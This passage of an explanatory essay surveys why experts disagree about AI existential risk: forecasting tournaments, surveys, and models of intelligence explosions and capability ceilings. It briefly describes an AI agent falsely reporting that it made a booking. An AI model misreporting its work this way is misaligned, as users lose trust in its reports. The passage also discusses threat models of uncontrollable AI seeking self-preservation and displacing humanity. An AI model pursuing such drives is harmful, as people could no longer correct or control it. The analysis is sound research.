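Progress in many AI capabilities turned out to matter little to the disagreement, although people often argue as if the next impressive model would settle it. The sceptics would change their views mainly in response to new lethal technologies and AI that visibly sought power. The concerned group cared more about whether alignment research was working, so news that reassured or alarmed one group would often have little effect on the other.

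### What they expected in the longer run

The two groups' median forecasts show where they agreed.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 0.12% | 20% |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
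| When will AI displace humans as the main force deciding the future? | 2450 | 2045 |
| Will AI have severe effects on humanity in the next 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |

Both groups thought that AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all cognitive work this century. If only such AI could cause the catastrophe, the medians imply that the risk once that AI exists is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. These figures are rough, since a group's medians need not describe any one person in it. But a difference over whether AI will reach the level of human experts cannot explain a gap that large.

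A higher ceiling might explain more of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of disagreement. The first is how long AI will take to get *far* beyond humans in every relevant field. The others are how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The groups' dates for when AI will displace humanity differ by 405 years.

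The groups' forecasts almost meet over a thousand years, but that question also covered more kinds of harm, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. Either the longer period or the broader list of harms could have narrowed the gap. The forecasts for the deaths of 60% of humanity help a little in separating the two, because they broaden the harm but keep the 2100 deadline, and the gap remains wide. The longer period therefore probably had more effect, though the 60% question left out non-fatal suffering.

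If so, much of the dispute is about *when* AI will become overwhelming. But the displacement question was about AI's power, which may lag well behind its ability. A sceptic could expect brilliant machines by 2090 and still expect people to control them for centuries.

The sceptics were still concerned about the risks they estimated. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance.

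The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, and it ran the project in the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was new. The results are weak evidence of how common each view is, but they show that thoughtful people can understand each other's arguments, all expect very capable AI, and still differ more than a hundredfold in their estimates of the danger.

### Where the arguments part

An adversarial collaboration takes months and needs willing opponents. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked instead for disagreements in existing conversations. They used 491 episodes, released between 2018 and March 2026, of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews with scientists and technologists.

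Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarise what each guest said about the effects of AI, and a third, GPT-4.1, combines their summaries. The same three models then turn each summary into conclusions and the premises that support them, including premises the guest left unstated. They sort the premises into five types: present or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements.

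To compare two guests, the models first check whether their conclusions contradict each other. If they do, the models identify the clashing premises and separate the *root* disagreements from those that would disappear if the guests resolved a root one. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments on existential risk, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of them.

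| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the pairs | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. The guests talked about facts more than anything else, but disagreed about them only half as often as that would suggest. Forecasts made up about a tenth of their premises but a quarter of their root disagreements.

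An exchange the models constructed between two guests from separate episodes illustrates these categories. Yann LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go, and he says people can use good systems against any that go rogue. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at about 99%, compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, even as it rewrote itself.

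The models found seven disagreements between these arguments and traced them to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good systems can make a failure recoverable, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt. LeCun and Yampolskiy differ over speed and control. Both reason about what happens when superintelligence comes, and in these arguments neither needs it to be impossible or certain to arrive within a given period.

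Other guests do rely on a ceiling. Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by the causal story behind them. Ten optimistic arguments, each from a different guest, rested on the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Six others held that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it is designed rather than evolved. Fourteen pessimistic arguments described a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans. There were 87 optimistic conclusions in all, so a low ceiling is a common reason for optimism but apparently far from the usual one. Some of the other arguments may still assume it tacitly.

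The 25.7% for forecasts doesn't measure how much of the disagreement is about the ceiling. Forecasts also include claims about speed, and a claim about the ceiling can count as causal, such as the claim that more computing power won't produce understanding.

The results also call for caution because people who spend three hours discussing technology with Fridman are not a representative sample of experts, and what they say may differ from what convinced them. The coding also depends on language models. Two doctoral students checked 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but the researchers had already spent months improving the instructions, and this check did not cover the later classification of disagreements. The percentages come from pairing every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, so each argument is counted many times. Koçak and colleagues allow for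 this in their margins of error and still find an excess of causal and forecasting disagreements.

The same method gives different results for other harms. In arguments about jobs, forecasts make up 47.8% of the root disagreements, because guests mainly dispute whether new jobs will replace old ones as they have before. In arguments about AI companions, a third of the disagreements concern values. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't deny that chatbots can make people less lonely, but he thinks human company is better in itself, and no discovery about the future of AI would settle whether it is.

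### Tools and agents

Field (2025) surveyed experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

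The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a *controllable tool*. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. Other experts see advanced AI as an *uncontrollable agent* and expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control. People in the first cluster generally want AGI sooner, which suggests they think it is possible. The beliefs that define the clusters are mostly about what capable AI would be like, rather than how capable AI can get.

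The ceiling does matter to some of them. In the survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and Field found that this belief was closely associated with others. Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce AGI. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with this and also that AGI was too distant to worry about. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that need no AGI, such as an attack planned with ordinary AI, or they may have answered the two questions in different frames of mind.

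Safety researchers differed from academics by 1.17 points on whether existing methods could produce AGI, and by 1.64 points on whether people could always turn AI off. This again suggests that experts disagree more about control than about capability. But the evidence is thin, because safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the sample and most came from a single fellowship programme, which Field himself belonged to. The response rate was also low, and people with strong opinions about AI risk had more reason to answer.

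Field also found that the least concerned experts knew least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. He concludes that better communication should begin with concepts like this one. But people who find the danger implausible have little reason to study it, so their lack of concern may be why they know less. The forecasting experiment also counts against his explanation, because its sceptics stayed sceptical after learning the arguments well enough to summarise them.

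### What the two sides expect before 2030

The essay in Asterisk grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where people from both sides spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development, were on one side. Narayanan and Kapoor were on the other.

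Their first point of agreement is that AI will be a normal technology *until* strong AGI exists. When AI automates one task, the people who did it can usually move to another, and some part of the work that AI still cannot do will slow the whole process. In AI research too, automating part of the work speeds up the rest, but not dramatically.

The second point is that strong AGI within the next decade would end this pattern. Such a system could take over both the old tasks and the new ones, leaving people no other work to move into. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether strong AGI will arrive that soon. In late 2025 the three forecasters' median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035, somewhat later than they had expected that spring. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

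Third, both sides thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat experts on most existing *benchmarks*, the standard tests of AI, and possibly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that had not yet been released. Results in 2026 fit this prediction. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score below 1%. By September the foundation had measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% under standard conditions.

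Narayanan and Kapoor add that excellent scores don't make the underlying job easy to automate. The other side agrees that there is a gap but thinks it is smaller. The scores themselves can also be unreliable. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and found that at least 59% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

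The fourth point works in the opposite direction. Nobody in the group would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A system can do well on average and still fail in ways no travel agent would, such as getting stuck on a page and then falsely reporting that it had made the booking. The group also expected that in early 2029 strong AGI would probably not exist, people would still do most work, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. That last forecast already looks doubtful, given the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI has since produced in one batch. How doubtful depends on how many of the manuscripts are correct, how much direction people gave the AI, and whether mathematics counts as science.

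Fifth, both sides think AI will be at least as important as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor even expect it to eventually automate most cognitive tasks, just as machines now do most physical work, but they think people will still have plenty to do, including controlling the AI. The essay's remaining points are mostly about policy.

One side expects advanced AI earlier than a larger panel does, and the other expects it later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reported that the panel's median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it comes before 2100. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did, so pessimism about capability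 can hardly explain why they are less worried about extinction.

### Beliefs about history

Some of the disagreement may come from beliefs that people held before they thought about AI. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini argue that whether AI will transform society is "analytically prior" to whether it will help or harm. They divide experts into *transformationalists* and sceptics. They trace the split to different views on questions about technological change that knowledge of computers cannot settle, such as whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether progress speeds up, stays steady or stalls.

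Their best example is a disagreement between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil used data that Modis had largely supplied to argue that technological progress accelerates without end. Modis thinks the same data fit the lower part of an S-curve, in which growth speeds up and then levels off. The two curves look much alike while growth is still accelerating, so the data so far can fit either forecast.

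Forecasters have made bad predictions both by assuming that growth would continue and by assuming that it would level off. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and concluded that progress would rise towards infinity by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90%.

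Fisher and Severini think transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof, because they must defend a whole series of assumptions about intelligence and history. This is fair to people who call AGI inevitable, but less fair to someone who gives it a 10% chance, and in the earlier example about 5% was enough to reverse Ruth's verdict. AGI also doesn't require exponential progress, since steady progress could reach it later. In the forecasting experiment, both sides objected that the other's outcome needed too many things to happen. The sceptics said that extinction required a long chain of failures, and the concerned group said that survival required a long chain of successes.

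That experiment does support the idea that views of history matter. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both starting points are about history rather than AI, and both groups kept theirs through eight weeks of argument about AI. Temperament may also play a part. Fisher and Severini note that Geoffrey Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood and described himself as "mildly depressed".

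### How much the ceiling explains

We can test whether a disagreement is about the ceiling by asking people to assume the other side's ceiling and seeing whether their view of the risk changes. Narayanan and Kapoor's view does change, at least in part, so their dispute with the *AI 2027* forecasters depends heavily on whether strong AGI can arrive within a decade. The forecasting sceptics' view hardly changes, because they already expect AI to surpass people at most cognitive work this century and still put the risk of existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand.

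Different assumptions about the ceiling on AI capability probably explain a large part of the disagreement between the normal-technology view and the superintelligence view. They explain much less of the disagreement among people who already expect very capable AI. Those people disagree mainly about how quickly AI would go from matching humans to far surpassing them, and whether anyone could control it then. These two questions are hard to separate, because slower progress would give people more time to learn how to control it.

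Values seem to explain the least of the disagreement, but this result comes from debates about extinction, which nearly all the participants want to avoid. The critics of the 2023 pause letter, however, were angry about whose suffering should come first, and people could disagree about that even if they agreed on every forecast about AI.

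## What could stop AI from becoming far more capable than people?

AI capability must have some limit, but a limit far above human ability would not remove any of the worries about superintelligence. Those worries depend on whether anything would stop AI close to the human level, or hold it there for decades.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists six kinds of ceiling. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might find some chaotic systems impossible to predict. The next is the limit of intelligence per unit of resource. If more intelligence takes more energy, a civilisation confined to one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars will eventually run short, and spreading to others is slow.

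The other four limits are lower and less permanent. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other program running on the same computers. Training data leave out much of what people know but never put into words. Progress may stall even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that began the process. New inventions or new data could raise any of these four limits, so a convincing argument that AI has reached one of them is a reason to expect a delay of unknown length.

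### The top of the scale

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to measure the intelligence of any agent, human or machine. Genewein and colleagues, who include both men, use it to put their idea of superintelligence on a mathematical footing. The Legg-Hutter score is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer program could describe, with simple tasks counting for more:

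score = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

The sum runs over all tasks. For each one, *V* is the reward the agent can expect to earn, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a task with a 20-bit description. A computer that can only play chess gets a very low score because chess is just one of many tasks.

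AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It begins with every computable hypothesis about the world it might be in and gives the simpler ones a higher probability. As observations come in, it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. At each step it takes the action that leads to the most long-run reward, averaged over the hypotheses and weighted by their probability. It explores only when the information is likely to bring more reward later. A specialised program could beat AIXI at a particular task, but no agent can score higher on average.

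Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation exactly. Programs can approximate it, and they improve with more computing power, but the crude versions need enormous increases in power for each equal gain. The theory supports the idea that intelligence has an upper limit and that the scale below it is continuous, with nothing special about the human level. It doesn't establish how far a real machine could move up that scale, or how useful that would be. Most computable tasks interest nobody, so a machine could raise its score a lot without getting better at medicine or law. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a version of this objection.

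Physics sets firmer limits. Signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information takes energy, and a finite region of space can hold only so much information. Some mathematical questions cannot be answered by any program, and others may take impossibly long to answer. A superintelligence would also not know everything, since its measurements would never be perfectly precise. And many things take time. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years lasts five years, unless someone can simulate the human body well enough to do without the trial.

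All of these limits apply to people too. They rule out an all-powerful machine, but they give no reason to expect machines to stop improving near human ability. The limits on computation are also less restrictive in practice than they seem, because they usually concern the hardest cases, and an approximate answer is often good enough.

### Why stop at the human level?

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together. A developer can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, run it faster on better computers, and give it far more working memory than any person has. Copies can also pool their experience, so if one spends a month mastering a branch of chemistry, the others could have the same knowledge almost at once. These advantages grow with computing power.

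Even if no single system surpassed a capable person, millions of fast copies together might. Genewein and colleagues set a high bar for superintelligence. It would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

This argument depends on quantity making up for quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it always can. The simplest economic models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might keep having the same mediocre ideas.

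Human organisations also benefit from their members' different skills. Groups of AI systems today benefit mostly from doing many things at once, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether near-identical copies could gain much from specialising. Their argument seems strong if a single AI system can match very good researchers, but much weaker if it can match only average ones.

### Seven obstacles

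Genewein and colleagues also list seven things that could slow or stop progress after AGI, and for each they suggest something that might overcome it. They leave the outcome open in every case.

| Obstacle | How it could stop progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new material for training | Simulations, learning by trial and error, and methods that need less data |
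| Money and natural resources | Spending, chips and energy cannot keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency and large-scale construction |
| The current method | Large neural networks cannot reach AGI, even with the extras developers now add | New methods, which weaker AI could help to find |
| Harder research | Researchers use up the easy discoveries | AI that chooses better experiments and costs less to run |
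| The abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Large groups of AI systems, or learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably grade work that is better than human work | AI that helps people to write tests and check answers |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead governments to cap AI | Commercial pressure and rivalry between countries |

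The problems of data and evaluation are connected. Developers may run out of good human-written text later this decade. AI can write more, but when developers repeatedly train models on the unfiltered output of earlier ones, performance levels off and can get worse. To avoid this, developers need to keep only the good output, which requires a way to identify it. This is easy in chess and Go because the rules determine who has won, and DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human by playing against itself. Programmers can also test computer code, and software can check a formal proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a foreign policy is wise.

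Ord points out that much of the recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks with checkable answers, and that performance may level off on tasks without them. If so, AI could far surpass people at mathematics and programming while staying near their level in work that depends on judgement.

The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Alexander Lerchner, who works with Genewein, suggests that AI trained on human writing inherits human concepts and may be unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues consider a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but with no science from Newton onwards. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. They are probably right, but nobody alive in 1650 could have done it either, because it took many people centuries of observation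 and experiment. An AI that could run its own experiments might make the same discoveries, though the experiments would take time.

### Feedback against diminishing returns

AI might shorten these delays by helping to build better AI. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so how far this recursive self-improvement could go depends on whether better AI speeds up research enough to compensate.

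Ord sets out a standard way to model the race. Let *A* be the capability of AI, and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

where *k* is a constant. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, with the same percentage gain every year. If *r* is below 1, the percentage gain shrinks as AI improves, so progress continues but fades. If *r* is above 1, the percentage gain keeps rising, and *A* reaches infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

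Economists have adapted their models of research to AI, using *A* for how much work AI can do on a given set of computers. In these models, *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. *λ* (lambda) is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and less if they duplicate one another's work. *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Growth in *A* speeds up if *λ* is greater than *β*. For example, if *λ* is 0.8, each doubling of *A* raises its yearly growth rate by about 23% when *β* is 0.5, but cuts it by about 19% when *β* is 1.1.

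Ideas do get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and others estimated that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at the same rate. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI systems that do research would be much easier to multiply than human researchers. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the number of AI researchers could rise 18-fold in little more than a year. This is a good answer to the need for more thinking, but the extra researchers would still have to run experiments and would need computers to do so.

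Ord's main contribution is to account for the time each improvement takes. The equation treats progress as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI systems that do research double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. With the time halving at each doubling, the total comes to four years, when the speed becomes infinite.

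Ord proves that a singularity is possible only if the time each cycle of improvement takes shrinks towards zero, and quickly enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time. If no cycle can take less than a week, there will be no singularity, however much each cycle improves AI. Cycles range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of manufacturing chips, and Ord thinks that each has some minimum length. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up for a while, settle into a very fast exponential, and finally level off. This is only mildly reassuring, since AI might level off far above human ability.

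*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI self-improvement with a single ratio. It multiplies the boost that better AI gives to research by the share of that boost that survives testing and deployment, then divides by the rate at which research gets harder. When the ratio is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away. The ratio can rise above 1 and then fall back as researchers exhaust a particular method, but a new method could start the process again.

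To show how much the boost matters, Burtsev supposes that without it AGI would take 24 years and superintelligence 96.

| Boost from AI | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Weak | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Nobody has measured the boost, and Burtsev chose these values to illustrate different outcomes, so the dates are not forecasts. In the weak case, the ratio never reaches 1, so there is no take-off, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years sooner. The boost affects the date of superintelligence much more than the date of AGI, so two people could roughly agree about when AGI will come and disagree by decades about how long the world would then have to prepare.

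### The work that people still have to do

Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks in AI research almost instantly. People still have to do the rest, and their pace will limit the whole. Tadepalli works out how much research would be possible. If *L* is the amount of human labour, *a* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *s* is how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, then research capacity cannot exceed

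*L* / (1 − *a*)^(1/(1 − *s*))

no matter how much computing power there is. The value of *s* lies between 0 and 1. At 0, one task cannot make up for another at all, just as extra wheels cannot make up for a missing bicycle frame.

With *s* at 0.5, the exponent is 2, so if AI does 90% of the tasks, the limit is 100*L*, or a hundred times what the same people could do alone. One factor of ten comes from researchers leaving the automated tasks to AI and concentrating on the remaining tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. Another factor of ten comes from the automated work becoming practically unlimited, which can partly make up for what is still scarce. For example, researchers who can run as many simulations as they like need to think less carefully about which ones to run.

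| Value of *s* | Limit when AI does 90% of tasks | Limit when AI does 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10*L* | 100*L* |
| 0.5 | 100*L* | 10,000*L* |
| 0.61 (Tadepalli's main estimate) | about 370*L* | about 134,000*L* |

Sceptics often say that AI research will always include some tasks that only people can do. The formula partly supports them, since unlimited computing power would not bring unlimited progress. But even a hundredfold increase in research capacity would be extraordinary, so a few such tasks would offer little protection against rapid change.

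The supply of AI labour may matter more than these limits. With *s* still at 0.5, suppose that AI can supply 100 times as much labour as the human researchers. Tadepalli's model then gives a research capacity of about 55*L* if AI can do 90% of the tasks, and about 101*L* if it can do 99%. The second figure is far below the limit of 10,000*L* because there isn't enough AI labour to reach it.

Tadepalli concludes that, without new chips or new people, AI progress could keep accelerating only if both *capability* (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and *efficiency* (how much work it does with a given amount of computing) improve fast enough. Rapid progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

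He then compares the past rate of improvement in capability and in efficiency with the growth of research effort. A result above 1 means doubling the effort has more than doubled the return. He gets 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the margins of error are so wide that either could be below 1. When he drew values at random from the ranges that published evidence supports, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

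The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other single source. Existing estimates of that rate differ about tenfold. The acceleration sustained itself in 85% of the draws with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

The capability figure may be too generous. It relies on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that AI succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and none longer. On his main estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. But some short tasks are hard because they need judgement, and AI may keep failing at them. He also leaves out the computing power needed to train new models and run experiments, which could delay everything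 else. But he assumes that the supply of chips stays fixed, when it is growing fast.

### Electricity and buildings

Chips need power, cooling and data centres, which all take time to build. Burtsev considers what would happen if software improved faster than the infrastructure needed to run it. In his example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as AGI, and the supply of computing grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. He applies this to his moderate case, in which the software takes about 12 years to get from AGI to superintelligence.

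If the world has eight times the computing that AGI needs when the software is ready, construction keeps supply ahead of need. If it has only twice as much, supply must grow another 50-fold before superintelligence can run. That growth takes about 16 years, so the shortage delays superintelligence by roughly four years. If the world has only three-quarters of the computing that AGI needs, AGI itself is delayed until more is built.

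These numbers are also invented, and the growth rate looks low compared with recent growth. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past decade, spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year. At that pace, computing would increase 100-fold in about three and a half years. The pace cannot last, because spending would be nearly 10,000 times higher after another decade, but nobody knows when it will slow. A shortage of power could delay superintelligence by years, which might be very valuable, but better software would shorten the delay by reducing the amount of computing needed.

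### The sceptics' case

Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, call it a strong assumption that growth could keep accelerating for long. Historically, processes that accelerate at first have usually run into some limit and levelled off, and the need for 18 times as many chip researchers shows how much more effort it can take just to keep a steady pace. Ord accepts that growth will level off, but replies that a model of accelerating growth could still describe AI correctly over a very large range of capability before it fails. Superintelligence could also arrive through slower growth, as it does in Burtsev's weak case. Thorstad's point is therefore a stronger argument against a sudden jump in capability than against AI eventually becoming far more capable than people.

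Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objects that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on how people measure it. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line. Ord gives chess as an example. Computers have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The objection is correct, and it should make people suspicious of graphs that shoot upwards, but the choice of scale doesn't change which games the computer can win. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists several more of Walsh's arguments, including that there may be nothing special about the human level that would set off rapid self-improvement. It still treats the arrival of AGI within a few decades, followed quickly by superhuman AI, as "a distinct possibility".

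Another argument is that an intelligent agent faces too many possibilities to consider them all. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that a chess player has about 30 moves to choose from at each of about 60 turns, which gives some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No computer could examine that many, and the real world is far more complicated. An agent therefore has to decide what is relevant without first considering everything, a difficulty known as the *frame problem*. If nothing could solve it, no machine could work out the best thing to do in the world at large.

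But people face the same explosion of possibilities and manage by ignoring nearly all of them. So does AlphaZero, which plays chess better than anyone without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. Heylighen says that language models avoid the problem because they have learned from human writing which continuations are plausible. He uses the frame problem mainly to argue that an AI with a single rigid goal, such as making paper clips, could not also be flexible enough to take over the world. That argument concerns an AI's goals and sets no limit on how capable AI could become. It also leaves open whether shortcuts learned from human writing would work on problems people have never written about.

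Yann LeCun expects systems trained on language alone to fall far short of human intelligence. Genewein and colleagues agree that enlarging such systems is not enough, and they report a fairly broad consensus that AI still needs better memory, the ability to keep learning after training, and more reliable decision-making. But developers now also train models by trial and error on many artificial tasks, and this stage has begun to use as much computing as the original training on text, or more. Even if LeCun is right about language, AI could still pass the limit he expects if researchers can supply what is missing. Genewein and colleagues think additions to existing systems might be enough, but they cannot rule out that some faults, such as making things up, will require a completely different approach.

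### The record so far

Predictions about the limits of AI have failed in both directions. Walsh quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". That prediction had not come true by 2023.

Some limits have also stopped holding AI back, sometimes because developers found a way around them. In 2024, researchers showed that repeatedly training models on their own output can make them worse. As far as anyone knows, that is still true of careless training, but AI-generated material that developers select or check has since become a major part of how they build new models.

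In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, listed ten things that AI might do by the end of the year. It gave five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. By mid-August, AI's progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecast. Every AI system had failed to solve the last problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but in July 2026 several systems got full marks. AI had also answered more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with software checking the proofs, though some readers doubted that AI could explain the results well enough for a leading journal.

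AI did less well at practical work. The author was unsure whether it could yet organise a birthday party for about 20 people, and thought a wedding for 100 was still far beyond it, although many customers would pay for the service. Organising a wedding takes months of dealing with caterers, relatives and changes of plan, and there is no simple way to check each decision. This fits the suggestion that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to verify.

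Overall, the author thought AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than expected. This estimate may be unreliable because the author chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI, and left much of the scoring to two AI models. The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 puzzle scores during 2026 is better evidence that AI can handle unfamiliar problems.

METR's time horizons cover a longer period. In the figures Tadepalli uses, the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting from 2023. But the longest tasks in the test take a person about 16 hours, and Ord notes METR's warning that the current version cannot estimate longer horizons. A very high result for a new model would show that it had exceeded the test's range, but not by how much. Ord adds that even an infinite horizon would mean only that AI never failed at the kind of routine computer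 work in the test. It might still learn slowly or lack originality.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI progress has begun to sustain itself. They trace the loops through which better AI leads to better AI, estimate how strongly each step affects the next, and multiply the effects together. For example, if a 1% improvement in AI raised research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research improved AI by 0.8%, the initial improvement would lead to a further improvement of only 0.4%, and each round would be smaller than the last. Their rough calculation in September 2026 suggested that the loops were not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger. They also allow that AI may improve more at the tests used in AI research than at other valuable work.

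Tadepalli's estimate, published a month later, looks more favourable to an explosion, but the two are compatible. His conditions describe where recent trends would eventually lead, so the loop could be too weak today and become strong enough as AI takes over more of the research. Both calculations rely on rough public data, and neither justifies confidence about whether the loop will take off. AI companies could measure much of what is missing. Cunningham and colleagues have listed figures the companies could feasibly publish, and Ord suggests requiring them to report how long each new generation of AI takes to build.

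## Would greater intelligence bring greater power?

Even an AI far better than people at reasoning, planning and research would still have to get things done in a world of laws, laboratories, customers and locked doors. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that predictions of catastrophe overlook this difficulty. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, and his colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor had made two testable predictions, and the first substantial results came in 2026.

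### Power through tools

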